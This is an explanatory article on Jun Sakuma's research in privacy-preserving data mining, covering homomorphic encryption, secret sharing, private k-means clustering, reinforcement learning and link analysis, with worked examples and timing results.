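# Jun Sakuma's research on privacy-preserving data mining and secure multiparty computation

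## What the protocols protect, from whom, and with which tools

Privacy-preserving data mining extracts results from data held by several parties without any party revealing its data to the others. One way to do this is secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only its output. The Japanese computer scientist Jun Sakuma has combined the two fields since about 2007, designing protocols for particular tasks in data mining and machine learning.

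In a typical case from marketing, two companies that mail catalogs each keep dated records of their customers, mailings and later purchases. A learning algorithm could use the combined records to find the mailing policy that earns the most over the long run, but both companies have promised their customers not to share their records. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Sakuma, Kobayashi and Wright, 2008) gives this as one motive for the work. Its other example is a pair of competing factories that could pass jobs to each other when overloaded, if they could decide when to do so without disclosing their backlogs. Sending all the data to a trusted party would solve both problems. The protocols aim to find the same policy that party would have found, without requiring one.

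Sakuma received a doctorate from the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2003, spent a year at IBM's Tokyo research lab and then returned to the institute as an assistant professor, according to the University of Tsukuba's profile *Jun Sakuma*. The early papers were mostly about genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by imitating natural selection. The first privacy paper listed under *Jun Sakuma* in the publication index dblp, from 2007, presents a privacy-preserving genetic algorithm for optimization. Privacy papers on clustering and reinforcement learning followed in 2008, on link analysis in 2009, on online prediction in 2010, and on encrypted analysis in the cloud from 2015. Sakuma moved to Tsukuba in 2009 and in 2016 also began to lead a team at RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute. Sakuma has been a professor in the Institute of Science Tokyo's School of Computing since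 April 2023, according to its page *SAKUMA JUN*, and is still listed as director on RIKEN's page *AI Security and Privacy Team*.

### Parties and their data

A few choices define any protocol of this kind, starting with how the data are split between the parties. Two hospitals that record the same facts about different patients have split their data by record, or horizontally. A bank and an insurer that know different things about the same people have split theirs by attribute, or vertically. A vertical split is harder to work with because no party can see even one complete case, whereas in a horizontal split each party can count its own cases and only the totals need protection. *Privacy-preserving decision trees over vertically partitioned data* deals with the vertical case for two or more parties.

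Sakuma and colleagues introduced two versions of these splits for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act in each situation. Under partitioning by time, only one party interacts with the environment at any moment, so each holds complete observations from its own stretch of time, as the catalog companies do. Under partitioning by observation, every party is present at every step but sees only its own part of the situation, as each factory sees only its own backlog. Partitioning by observation is more general, since one can always rewrite data split by time as data split by observation. They treated the two separately because the simpler case, partitioning by time, allows a more efficient protocol.

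Protocols also differ in how many parties take part and what each one does. Ohata (2020), in *Recent Advances in Practical Secure Multi-Party Computation*, distinguishes input parties, who own the secrets, from computing parties, who run the protocol. In the reinforcement learning paper, the same two agents play both roles. In a cloud service, many clients send in their data in protected form and a few servers run the protocol.

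Sakuma and colleagues assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but keep every message and try to work out other people's data from those messages. A malicious party may also send false messages or stop halfway. Ohata calls security against semi-honest parties the basic and minimum notion in the field. It suits companies that have signed a contract and fear a curious employee more than sabotage, but it offers little protection against a partner who is prepared to cheat.

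Formally, a protocol is private against semi-honest parties if, for each party, an efficient algorithm called a simulator can produce a convincing fake of everything that party sees during a run, using only the party's own input and output. What a party sees consists of its input, its random choices and the messages it receives. If such a simulator exists, the messages teach the party nothing beyond its own input and output, because it could have generated convincing fakes of them itself. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2008), a survey, discusses common errors in papers that apply these methods to data mining.

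With three or more parties, collusion also matters, because two of them may pool what they saw to learn the data of a third. Any claim of privacy therefore needs to include the size of the largest coalition the protocol can withstand. Ohata gives the example of three servers using a scheme in which one server alone learns nothing, but any two can reconstruct the data together. Ohata also objects that researchers often measure speed with all the servers on one local network. In practice, this means one administrator runs them all, which makes it hard to maintain that the servers would not collude.

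Finally, someone has to receive the answer. In the marketing case, both companies learn the finished policy, and the stated requirement is that neither learns anything it could not infer from that policy and its own records. This rules out any protocol that reveals intermediate results, but the policy itself may still reveal something about the other company's records.

### What the answer gives away

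Input privacy means that the computation reveals nothing about the inputs beyond what the output implies. Output privacy limits what anyone can infer about the inputs from the published result.

Minami (南, 2024), in *データ利活用のためのプライバシー保護技術*, a public lecture at Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics, uses a sum to show that a result can reveal private inputs even when the protocol that computes it is secure. If two people use a flawless protocol to compute the total of their private numbers, each can subtract their own number from the total to get the other's. Better cryptography would not help, because the leak comes from the total they chose to compute.

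Official statistics have the same problem. One of Minami's sample tables gives total incomes by region and occupation, and one cell covers two people with a combined income of 363. If one of them earns 200, that person can work out that the other earns 163. Statistical offices have rules of thumb to prevent this. One rule is to publish a total only if at least ten people contribute, so that nine would have to collude to expose the tenth. Another is to withhold a total when one contributor accounts for most of it, say 70 percent, because the total is then a fair estimate of that contributor's value.

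Such rules assume that nine people will not collude. Differential privacy does not need this assumption. It guarantees that one person's data barely changes the probability of any output, whatever the others know or share. Methods usually achieve this by adding noise, which makes the answer less accurate. The 2008 protocols add no such noise and provide only input privacy, so their encryption does not limit what each of the two catalog companies could learn about the other's customers from a joint mailing policy.

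### Adding numbers under encryption

The early papers mainly use additively homomorphic encryption. This is a kind of public-key encryption, so anyone can encrypt a number, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. Anyone can also add encrypted numbers by combining their ciphertexts. The best-known additive scheme is Pascal Paillier's, which is simple enough to work through with small numbers.

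The key owner picks two primes, here 3 and 5, keeps them secret, and publishes their product n = 15 together with a number g = 16. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random number r that has no factor in common with n (the randomizer) and computes

c = gᵐ · rⁿ mod n²

where "mod n²" means the remainder after division by n², in this case 225. With randomizer 2, the number 3 becomes 16³ · 2¹⁵ mod 225 = 53. With randomizer 7, the number 4 becomes 16⁴ · 7¹⁵ mod 225 = 223. Now someone who has no private key multiplies the two ciphertexts: 53 × 223 = 11,819, which leaves 119 on division by 225. When the key owner decrypts 119, the result is 7.

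It works because exponents add when powers are multiplied. The product contains 16³ · 16⁴ = 16⁷, and the two randomizers multiply to 2 · 7 = 14, so 119 is an ordinary encryption of 7. To decrypt it, the owner uses the secret primes to find 4, the least common multiple of 3 − 1 and 5 − 1. Raising any ciphertext to that power removes the randomizer. Here 119⁴ mod 225 = 196, and (196 − 1)/15 = 13, which is four times the message, modulo 15. Multiplying by 4 undoes that factor, since 4 · 4 = 16 equals 1 modulo 15, and 13 · 4 = 52 equals 7 modulo 15.

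The scheme also allows two further operations. Multiplying k copies of a ciphertext together multiplies the hidden number by k. For example, 53 encrypts 3, and 53² mod 225 = 109, which decrypts to 6. Multiplying by an encryption of zero changes the ciphertext without changing the message. The number 143 encrypts zero, and 53 · 143 mod 225 = 154 still decrypts to 3. Protocols need this re-randomization when one party picks an entry from an encrypted table and sends it back, because the other party would otherwise recognize the entry.

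Hidden numbers wrap around at the modulus n, so in the toy scheme 8 + 9 comes out as 2. Sakuma and colleagues therefore have to assume that the rewards, once scaled up to whole numbers, never add up to more than the modulus. There is also no operation for multiplying two hidden numbers or for finding which is larger. Fully homomorphic encryption later removed the first of these restrictions. The toy scheme is insecure because 15 is easy to factor. The 2008 experiments used Damgård and Jurik's generalization of Paillier's scheme with 1024-bit keys.

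### Shared keys, shared numbers and generic computation

A single key owner can read every ciphertext returned to it. When that is unacceptable, the parties can use threshold decryption. They all encrypt with the same public key, but each holds a different private key, and decryption works only if a set number of them cooperate. The factories' protocol requires both factories to cooperate, so neither can decrypt anything alone.

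Secret sharing similarly hides the numbers themselves, by splitting each one into random pieces. To share 7 modulo 15 between two parties, one party gets a random number, say 12, and the other gets 10, since 12 + 10 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 7. Each piece alone is a random number between 0 and 14 and reveals nothing about the shared number. Adding two shared numbers takes no communication, because each party adds its own pieces. Multiplication takes more work. In the method Ohata describes, the parties first prepare shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. To multiply x and y, they reveal x − a and y − b, in which the random numbers mask x and y. Each party then computes its share of xy from these differences and the pieces it already holds.

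Once parties can add and multiply this way, they can in principle compute anything. Generic secure computation runs a whole function through an all-purpose protocol. Sakuma's early papers call this secure function evaluation, or SFE. The classic two-party version is Andrew Yao's garbled circuit. One party writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and encrypts each gate's table of possible results. The other receives keys that match the actual inputs. At each gate, these keys open exactly one entry, which contains the key for the next gate, and this continues until the answer appears. The protocol takes only a few rounds of messages, but the messages are large. According to Ohata, each AND gate requires sending more than one ciphertext of, for example, 128 bits, so a million AND gates would require more than 16 megabytes.

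### Where the expensive tool goes

The cryptographic approach to data mining began with the problem of large inputs. In *Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, Lindell and Pinkas (2002) considered two parties with confidential databases who want to run ID3, a standard method for learning decision trees, on the union of the two. Generic protocols could do this in theory but were "of no practical use" with databases of realistic size, so Lindell and Pinkas designed a protocol for this one task, with few rounds of communication and reasonable bandwidth. ID3 chooses each question in the tree by a measure built on logarithms of counts, and a secure way to compute the logarithm was one of their main contributions. Ryger, Kardes and Wright later found a minor error in that step. They also describe the general recipe, which combines general-purpose and specialized components. Wright is the third author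 of the reinforcement learning paper, which names Lindell and Pinkas as the pioneers.

Sakuma's early protocols follow that approach with little variation. They do additions under encryption and use generic secure computation only where addition is not enough, mostly for comparison and division. They need comparison to find the best of several hidden values. They need division because the encryption handles only whole numbers, so they must scale up a factor such as 0.1 before using it and divide out the scaling afterwards.

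The division step shows how the tools work together. Suppose party B holds the ciphertext 119, which encrypts the hidden value 7 under party A's key, and the two parties want to halve that value and drop the remainder.

1. B picks a random number, 12, subtracts it under encryption and sends the result to A.
2. A decrypts and gets 7 − 12, which is 10 modulo 15. To A this is a random number. The two now hold 10 and 12, which are shares of 7.
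3. They feed the shares into a small generic computation, which adds them, divides by 2 and returns the quotient 3 as two new shares, say 5 for A and 13 for B.
4. A encrypts the 5 and sends it to B.
5. B adds 13 under encryption and has a ciphertext of 18, which is 3 modulo 15.

Neither party has seen the 7 or the 3, and the circuit in the middle had to handle only two numbers, however large the databases were. Under a general theorem, a protocol assembled this way from private parts is itself private against semi-honest parties. Ohata notes that the theorem fails for malicious parties, so swapping in stronger parts is not enough to protect against them. The generic steps also still take a lot of computation. When Sakuma and colleagues timed their reinforcement learning protocol, private division and comparison took up most of the computation.

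## Clustering and reinforcement learning on data held by separate parties

### A thousand users with one record each

Most protocols for private data mining in the early 2000s assumed two organizations, each with a large database. Sakuma and Kobayashi (2007), in *Privacy-aware k-means Clustering in Peer-to-Peer Network*, instead considered what they called the user-centric case, in which each person keeps only their own record on their own machine. In their example of an epidemic, hospitals have patients' medical histories, patients have records of where they drove, and clustering the two together could help locate the source. There are then roughly as many parties as patients, too many for earlier protocols to handle. In the most flexible one, by Jagannathan and Wright, communication grows with the square of the number of parties. The earlier protocols also require all parties to stay synchronized,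 which is unrealistic in a large network where machines drop out without warning.

The clustering method is k-means, which sorts records into k groups. It starts from a random grouping, then repeatedly averages the records in each group to find its center and moves each record to the group with the nearest center. The 2007 design has a server and about 1,000 nodes, one per user. The server manages addresses, issues a public key and keeps the private key, but it holds no records.

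The nodes compute averages by gossip. In ordinary gossip averaging, two nodes chosen at random exchange numbers, and both replace their number with the average of the two. After enough exchanges, every node's number is close to the overall average, and the number of exchanges each node needs barely depends on the size of the network. But each node reveals its original number to the first node it exchanges with.

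Encrypting the numbers with the server's Paillier key hides them, but then the nodes can add and cannot halve. So they only add, and keep count of the halvings they still owe. Suppose one node has 6 and another has 10. They combine their ciphertexts into an encrypted 16 and mark it as cycle 1, which means that whoever decrypts it should divide by 2 and read it as 8. If one of them next meets a node with an encrypted 4, still at cycle 0, the 4 first has to be doubled to match. The sum is 16 + 8 = 24 at cycle 2, which reads as 24/4 = 6, the average of 8 and 4. In general, when a ciphertext c at cycle t meets a ciphertext c′ at an earlier cycle t′, the result is

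c · c′^(2^(t − t′))

at cycle t + 1. A weighted version of the protocol averages only the records in one cluster, so each node ends up with all k centers in encrypted form.

Each node then has to find the center nearest to its record x, which it knows, among centers it cannot read. For two centers μ₁ and μ₂, the difference between the squared distances is

|x − μ₁|² − |x − μ₂|² = |μ₁|² − |μ₂|² − 2x · (μ₁ − μ₂)

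Computing the last term only requires multiplying hidden numbers by known ones, which Paillier's scheme allows. Squaring the centers requires multiplying hidden numbers by each other, which the scheme does not allow, so the nodes run a second gossip average to produce the squares. The node and the server then run a comparison protocol, in which the node learns which of two centers is nearer and the server learns only whether the two distances are equal. Repeating this for pairs of centers in random order gives the nearest one.

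Sakuma and Kobayashi measured the computing time for one iteration of k-means and left out communication, because the messages are short.

| Setting | Key length | Averaging, per node | Comparison, at the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nodes, 2 clusters, 2 attributes | 512 bits | 14.9 s | 26.4 s |
| 1,000 nodes, 3 clusters, 6 attributes | 1,024 bits | 151 s | 3,880 s |
| The same with 20 servers in parallel | 1,024 bits | 151 s | 194 s |

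The nodes work in parallel, but one server has to answer all of them, so a single iteration with 1,000 nodes takes more than an hour. The server's time grows almost 150-fold between the first two rows. Ten times the nodes and one and a half times the clusters make 15 times as many requests, and the longer key probably accounts for most of the remaining factor of ten. For 20 servers, the paper's text gives a total of 245 seconds, but the times in its table add up to 345.

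In the later paper *Large-Scale k-Means Clustering with User-Centric Privacy Preservation*, Sakuma and Kobayashi (2008) combined gossip with a decentralized cryptographic protocol. They report that the method's complexity grows only logarithmically with the number of parties and that it scales to a million parties.

### What the nodes and the server find out

Ideally, each node would learn only its own cluster label and the server would learn nothing. Sakuma and Kobayashi concede that the 2007 protocol does not achieve this. In every iteration, each node learns the order of its distances to all the centers, and the server learns how often each node's distances tie. They argue that this reveals very little, because the nodes never see the centers and the server does not know which centers tied.

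The argument is convincing for a node acting alone. A later design, *Lightweight Trustworthy Distributed Clustering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), uses secret sharing instead of encryption and lets everyone see the centers. In that design, if only one node changes cluster between two iterations, colluding nodes can work out its record by comparing the sums before and after. Encrypting the centers prevents this but makes the result less useful, because users learn which cluster they belong to but not what its members have in common. To trace an epidemic, someone would still have to decrypt the centers.

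Hegde, Möllering and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, surveyed 59 private clustering protocols and found only ten that reveal nothing beyond the output. They exclude the 2010 version of the user-centric protocol from the ten because it reveals cluster assignments before the final iteration. Their main concern is that when two hospitals cluster their data together, these assignments can tell one hospital how many similar patients the other has. The leak is milder when each user sees only their own assignments.

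Collusion with the server is much more serious. Before the first iteration, every node encrypts its record and broadcasts it to all the others, in preparation for computing the squared centers. Every node therefore holds a ciphertext of every other user's record, which the server can decrypt. A single node that forwarded these ciphertexts to the server would expose all 1,000 records. Dropping the broadcast would not prevent this, since a node's first gossip message also contains its encrypted starting value. Whoever runs the server could also join the network as a user. The paper's security theorem covers only semi-honest parties who do not pool what they see, so it does not rule out these attacks. Threshold decryption would help by splitting the key among several holders. Sakuma and Kobayashi name it as future work, though their reason is that the server is a bottleneck.

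### Two attempts to improve on it

Aoki and Kikuchi (2010), in *Improvement of privacy in distributed asynchronous secure k-means clustering scheme*, tried to make the protocol more efficient. They replaced distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A node can compute the encrypted product μ · x by itself, without the second gossip average. It then picks two centers, subtracts one encrypted similarity from the other, multiplies the difference by n and sends the result to the server, which decrypts it and returns its sign. After k − 1 such rounds, run as a knockout tournament, the node has found the most similar center. Each node also uses its own estimates of the centers, so the nodes do not have to agree on them first.

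The saving weakens privacy. Aoki and Kikuchi define n as the number of nodes, which the server knows, so the server can recover the exact difference between two similarities. The 2007 protocol revealed only ties to the server. Accuracy also suffers because their protocol compares the plain products μ · x without dividing by the length of μ. This favors longer center vectors, and the averaging step makes the vectors of large clusters longer. The only test on real data used 90 searches by six people, sorted into three clusters, and one person changed cluster. Aoki and Kikuchi give no running times, so the gain in speed is unmeasured.

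In *Collusion-resistant privacy-preserving data mining* (2010), Yang, Nakagawa and colleagues, with Sakuma as fourth author, study how to compute the ratio of two sums, each spread over m parties, when parties may collude. A cluster center is such a ratio, the total of the members' records divided by the number of members. If the parties published the two sums separately, all but one could collude and find the remaining party's data by subtraction, as in Minami's example.

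Their solution multiplies both sums by the same secret number. Yang and Nakagawa (2013), in *Collusion-Resistant Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, explain the steps:

1. Party i has private inputs xᵢ and yᵢ and picks a random number zᵢ.
2. The product of the sums of x and z consists of terms xᵢzⱼ, each involving at most two parties. Every pair of parties uses homomorphic encryption to split its terms into random shares.
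3. Each party adds up its shares and publishes the total. The totals add up to p, which is the sum of x times the sum of z.
4. The parties do the same with y and z to get p′.
5. They divide p by p′. The sum of z cancels, leaving the ratio they want.

Even m − 1 colluding parties learn nothing from the shares themselves. Every pair of parties has to interact, so the total work grows with m², but many pairs can work at once, so the running time grows only with m.

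Yang and Nakagawa later found that step 3 leaks information, because the parties learn p, which they don't need to know. Suppose ten colluders have random numbers that add up to 5 and x inputs close to zero, and the remaining party has x = 0.6 and z = 0.5. Then p = 0.6 × 5.5 = 3.3. The colluders know that the missing z lies between 0 and 1, so x must lie between 3.3/6 = 0.55 and 3.3/5 = 0.66. The leak depends on the colluders' x inputs being small. If those inputs add up to 5, the same calculation gives bounds of 0.13 and 1.16, which are almost useless because every input is below 1 anyway. The repair replaces the division with a sum of T powers (a Taylor series), so that the parties can compute the ratio from shares and publish nothing else. It takes about T times as long, and the answer is approximate.

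### Updating a table nobody can read

Clustering needs averages and comparisons. Reinforcement learning is harder to do under encryption because every step changes a stored number on which later steps build. Sakuma and colleagues worked mainly with SARSA, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the action earns a reward r and leads to state s′, where the agent chooses action a′. The correction to the old entry is

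ΔQ = α(r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where the learning rate α sets the size of the correction and the discount factor γ sets the weight of the future.

In the case of the two catalog companies, where the data are split by time, company A first learns from its own records without any encryption. It then encrypts its table with its own key and sends it to company B, which has to go on learning in a table it cannot read. B sees its own customers' states and actions in full, so it knows which entry to change. The formula only adds hidden numbers and multiplies them by known ones. But α and γ are usually fractions, so the companies agree on a number K that makes αK and αγK whole and a number L that makes the rewards whole. Writing e for encryption with A's key and c(s, a) for an encrypted entry, B computes

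e(KΔQ) = e(Lr)^(αK) · c(s′, a′)^(αγK) · c(s, a)^(−αK)

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, K can be 100. If L is 1,000, the reward is 1, the next entry is 500 and the old entry is 300, then the hidden result is 10 · 1,000 + 9 · 500 − 10 · 300 = 11,500, which is 100 times the true correction of 115.

B has to remove that factor before it can add the correction to the old entry. If B scaled up the table instead, each update would bring another factor of 100, and after about 150 updates the numbers would no longer fit a 1,024-bit modulus. So B runs the private division with A at every step. Here, B obtains an encrypted 115 and updates the entry to 415. L can stay because it scales the whole table equally and does not affect which action is best. A large L also keeps the rounding error from the division small. When A's turn comes again, a generic computation re-encrypts the table with B's key and the companies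 swap roles.

The factories' case is harder because neither factory sees the whole situation, so neither knows which entry to change. The factories use threshold decryption, and factory A stores the encrypted table. At each step, A selects the entries that match its own backlog and action, re-randomizes them and sends them to B. B picks the one that matches its own side and computes the encrypted correction, again with a private division. A would learn B's backlog if B returned only that correction and its position in the table, so B sends a table of corrections for all combinations, with encryptions of zero wherever its own backlog or action does not match. A adds the relevant corrections to its table but cannot tell which one is nonzero. In the experiment below, the table has 144 entries, so B sends 144 ciphertexts to change one entry.

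### Why better actions reveal more

Sakuma and colleagues' original requirement, which they call Statement 1, is that agents learn only the final policy and what it implies. The protocol meets this requirement when agents choose their actions at random during learning, because random choices do not depend on the table and so reveal nothing about it.

Agents usually learn with ε-greedy selection, which means taking the action that currently looks best (the greedy action) and occasionally a random one. To find the greedy action, the parties privately compare the hidden entries for the current state. In the factories' case, B first shuffles its own options so that each party learns only its own half of the best joint action. But each agent has to know its own action to take it, so if A's best action in some state changes between visits, A can tell that an update reversed the order of two entries,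 and that update may have depended on B's data. Statement 2 therefore allows the agents to learn the whole series of greedy actions as well as the final policy. Some of this disclosure is unavoidable in the load-balancing task, since each factory notices when the other passes it a job.

### Two experiments

Sakuma and colleagues ran both tasks in Java on a 1.2 GHz machine, with a 2004 system called Fairplay for the generic steps. The times they report are:

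| Task | Pooled data | Each agent alone | Private protocol | Generic secure computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, random actions | 0.901 s | 0.457 s | 4,710 s | over 7 million s |
| Random walk, ε-greedy | 0.946 s | 0.481 s | 33,600 s | over 7 million s |
| Load balancing, ε-greedy | 5.11 s | 5.81 s | 885,000 s | over 20 million s |

The random walk is a line of 40 states, with a reward for reaching the end. Agent A and then agent B each learn for 15,000 steps. With random actions, the private protocol took about 78 minutes and produced the same policy as learning from pooled data. That policy reached the goal in 40 steps in all 30 trials. Agents learning alone reached it in 8 of 30 trials and needed 247 steps on average, but they had half as much experience. More experience is easy to generate in a simulation, so the comparison is more relevant to companies whose past records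 are limited.

Load balancing is a better test of cooperation. Each of two factories has a backlog of zero to five jobs, earns less as its backlog grows and can pass a job to the other for a small penalty. Factories that learned alone adopted selfish policies and earned an average reward of 84.2, against 90.0 with the private protocol or pooled data. Sakuma and colleagues also tried a faster compromise in which the factories share their rewards but not their backlogs. It earned 87.4, more than half of the possible gain, and took 5.24 seconds, compared with about ten days for the private protocol.

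### What counted as practical

Ten days is practical only compared with generic secure computation. The protocol was about 1,500 times faster than that on the random walk with random actions and at least 22 times faster on load balancing, but about 5,000 and 170,000 times slower, respectively, than learning from pooled data. A company might accept an overnight run to learn a mailing policy from old records, but factories that need to adapt to this week's orders could not wait ten days for a problem with 36 joint states. The protocol also used 1,024-bit keys. The usual minimum is now 2,048 bits, which would make the encrypted operations several times slower on the same machine.

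The advantage over generic methods also depended on how slow those methods were at the time. In their survey of clustering, Hegde and colleagues call several protocols built on Paillier's scheme computationally intensive. The fastest fully private k-means protocol they found uses garbled circuits, the generic technique that Sakuma's early work tried to use as little as possible. Li and colleagues judge that the user-centric design, which combines Paillier encryption, generic computation and gossip, scales better than two-party designs but needs too much computation and bandwidth for sensor networks.

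Encryption has since become competitive again on slow networks. *Privacy-Preserving Vertical K-Means Clustering* (Mazzone, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) uses a fully homomorphic scheme that packs many numbers into each ciphertext. Its method clusters 100,000 points in under three minutes with 73 megabytes of communication, while the best earlier method needed more than a day and 101 gigabytes. The data are split by attribute among a few organizations, so the method does not solve the user-centric problem. It also reveals the cluster centers after every iteration, with noise added for differential privacy. *Differentially Private Federated k-Means Clustering with Server-Side Data* (Scott, Lampert and Saulpic, 2025) applies differential privacy to clustering data that stay on users' own devices, a setting close to the one Sakuma and Kobayashi had in mind.

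Recent work on privacy in reinforcement learning relies heavily on the same two ideas. In federated reinforcement learning, agents keep their experience on their own machines and share only model updates. Other methods add noise to make the learned policy differentially private. Both approaches need far less computation than encrypting every update. But shared updates can leak information, and noise usually reduces the reward somewhat, whereas the 2008 protocol gave the agents essentially the same policy they would have learned from pooled data.

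## Ranking and prediction when links and expert advice are secret

### Networks that no one sees whole

In many networks the secret is the relationship itself, whereas in clustering and reinforcement learning it is the records. When one firm buys from another, both know about the trade and its value, but they may want to keep this from other firms. Sakuma and Kobayashi (2009), in *Link Analysis for Privately Weighted Graphs*, treat such a network as a private graph, in which only the two firms joined by a link know about it. The firms are the nodes, a purchase is a link from buyer to seller, and the amount spent is the link's weight. Every node is also a computer that can send messages to any other node, linked or not.

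Each node knows its own outgoing links. Sakuma and Kobayashi distinguish three models by what a node knows about its incoming links. Patterson (2010) gives an example of each in the lecture slides *Link Analysis for Private Weighted Graphs*.

| Model | What a node knows about incoming links | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-aware | Where they come from and their weights | Trade between firms |
| Link-aware | Where they come from | Phone calls, if the person called doesn't know how much the caller phones other people |
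| Link-unaware | Nothing | Confidential ratings of colleagues |

The task is to rank the nodes with PageRank, a method best known for ranking web pages. PageRank is based on a walker who usually follows a random link from the current node but sometimes, with probability ε, jumps to a random node anywhere in the network. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there, so a firm scores highly if high-scoring firms buy from it. The usual way to compute the scores is power iteration, in which every node starts with some score and repeatedly divides it among the nodes it links to until the scores stop changing.

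### PageRank on encrypted scores

PrivateRank, Sakuma and Kobayashi's protocol, runs the power iteration under encryption, with threshold decryption.

1. Each firm works out what share of its score goes to each supplier and multiplies the shares by a large number L to make them whole. The starting scores are whole numbers that add up to K.
2. For each supplier, the firm raises its encrypted score to the power of that supplier's share and sends the result.
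3. Each firm multiplies the ciphertexts it receives from its customers, which adds up the hidden contributions.
4. The firms repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores converge.
5. Each firm decrypts its own final score with the help of its suppliers.

The random jumps complicate step 3. Because the walker can jump from any node to any other, every firm passes a little of its score to every other firm, and a direct implementation would need messages between all pairs. Sakuma and Kobayashi avoid this by using the fact that everyone knows the total of all scores, even though nobody knows the scores. Write S for that total, n for the number of firms, q for the hidden scores and b for the scaled shares. Firm i's new score is

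new qᵢ = Σ bⱼᵢqⱼ + (Lε/n) · (S − Σ qⱼ)

where both sums run only over i's customers. The second term covers all the other firms at once.

Suppose firms A, B, C and D have scores of 30, 20, 40 and 10, the jump probability is 0.2 and the scaling factor L is 20. A buys from D and one other firm, B buys only from D, and C does not buy from D. A's scaled share for D is 20 · (0.8/2 + 0.2/4) = 9, and B's is 20 · (0.8 + 0.2/4) = 17, so together they contribute 9 · 30 + 17 · 20 = 610. C and D each have a scaled share of 20 · 0.2/4 = 1, so they contribute their combined score. Subtracting A's and B's scores from the total gives this as 100 − 50 = 50, so D does not need a message from C. The sum is 660, which is 20 times D's correct new score of 33.

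For this update, D needs both A's encrypted score and A's encrypted contribution. A has to re-randomize the contribution before sending it. Otherwise D could raise the encrypted score to the power 17, then 9, and so on until the result matched the contribution, which would reveal how many suppliers A has.

PrivateRank divides a firm's score equally among its suppliers, regardless of how much the firm spends with each. Sakuma and Kobayashi also give a version that uses the amounts but leaves out the random jumps. Their longer conference paper, *Link analysis for private weighted graphs* (2009), also covers HITS, another well-known ranking method. In all of these methods, each firm learns only its own score, so no one has a ranking unless the firms publish their scores.

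### Room for about 50 updates

Each update multiplies the hidden scores by L again, so after t updates they add up to K · Lᵗ. If K and L are both 2²⁰, or about a million, the total is 2 to the power 20(t + 1), and a 1,024-bit plaintext space has room for 50 updates before the numbers wrap around. Fifty is usually enough, because with a jump probability of 0.15, each update reduces the error to at most 85 percent of its previous size, which leaves about 0.03 percent of the initial error after 50 updates. For longer runs, the nodes can remove the accumulated factor with a private division like the one in the reinforcement learning protocol.

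Sakuma and Kobayashi timed one update for a node with 100 links:

| Method | Time per update | What the node learns besides its final score |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized ranking without encryption | 0.015 ms | Each neighbor's contribution |
| PrivateRank, one key set for all | 679 ms | Nothing |
| PrivateRank, collusion-resistant | 1,740 ms | Nothing |
| Generic secure computation, relaxed | 63,400 ms | Its own score after every update |

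The generic version is relaxed because it runs each update separately and returns the intermediate scores. A strict version would take even longer. At these rates, 50 updates take PrivateRank 34 seconds of computation, or 87 seconds with collusion resistance. Each node's work grows with its number of links and does not depend on the size of the network. But Sakuma and Kobayashi simulated everything on one machine and left out network time. In a real network, every round would also wait for the slowest firm.

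Collusion resistance justifies its extra overhead. With a single key set, a firm with only one supplier must be able to decrypt its score with that supplier's help, so two keys must be enough for decryption. Any two firms could then pool their keys and decrypt whatever their customers had sent them. The collusion-resistant version restricts each key set to part of the network.

### Predicting infections from secret contacts

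The same kind of update can spread information other than scores. In *Privacy Preserving Semi-supervised Learning for Labeled Graphs* (2011), Arai and Sakuma use it to predict who has an infection. The nodes are people, the links are physical contacts, and some of the people have been tested. People may be willing to tell their contacts that they have the flu, but with sexually transmitted infections both the contacts and the test results are sensitive.

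Their protocol runs a standard method called label propagation on encrypted scores. Each person has a score for "infected" and another for "not infected". At every step, a person's new score is α times the average of their contacts' scores plus (1 − α) times their own test result, which counts as zero for both labels if they haven't been tested. Contacts send each other encrypted scores, and at the end each person decrypts only their own.

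Arai and Sakuma tested the protocol on a real network of 288 students and their sexual contacts, with made-up infections. It took 10.7 seconds, compared with 88.4 minutes for a relaxed generic version, and its predictions were the same as those of ordinary label propagation with all test results disclosed. They set L to 1,000 and removed the accumulated factor every 100 updates, when it had reached 10³⁰⁰, close to the limit for a 1,024-bit key.

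Hiding a message's sender takes far longer than hiding its contents. In a link-unaware network, a person must not find out who links to them, so the nodes use onion routing. The sender wraps the message in layers of encryption and passes it through a chain of relays, each of which removes one layer to reveal only the next address. With onion routing, a single update took a few minutes when nodes had up to 8 links and a few hours when they had up to 512. Without it, an update took a few seconds even with about 1,000 links.

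### When a few organizations hold the network

PrivateRank assumes that every firm or person takes part with their own computer. More often, a few companies each hold part of a network. Morii's master's thesis at the University of Tokyo extended Sakuma and Kobayashi's work to this case. Each party has a whole private graph over the same set of nodes, and the parties want to rank the nodes in the merged graph, whose weights are the sums of the weights in their graphs.

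The parties first compute the walker's transition probabilities as secret shares. Each probability is a ratio of two sums, the same problem that the 2010 collusion-resistant protocol addressed. The parties also secret-share the scores. Every update multiplies the shared probabilities by the shared scores, which produces some terms that one party can compute alone and others that involve two parties. To compute the terms that involve two parties, each pair runs a secure scalar product, which multiplies two private lists of numbers entry by entry and returns shares of the total. At the end, everyone learns all the scores. The parties cannot skip missing links, because they must not know which links are missing. Each pair therefore needs a scalar product of length n for each of n nodes, and the work per update grows with n², whereas PrivateRank's grows with the number of links.

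*POPPY* (2026), by Guichemerre, Allard and colleagues, avoids this overhead by dividing the network's nodes among several data centers, each of which sees all the outgoing links of its own nodes. It ranks the nodes using a fully homomorphic scheme that packs tens of thousands of scores into one ciphertext. The scheme can also approximate division, so the system can rescale encrypted scores, which it must do to compute HITS. The parties are semi-honest, as in the 2009 work, but all of them know which links run between data centers. This may suit banks that already see their customers' payments, but not firms that want to hide their trades from everyone.

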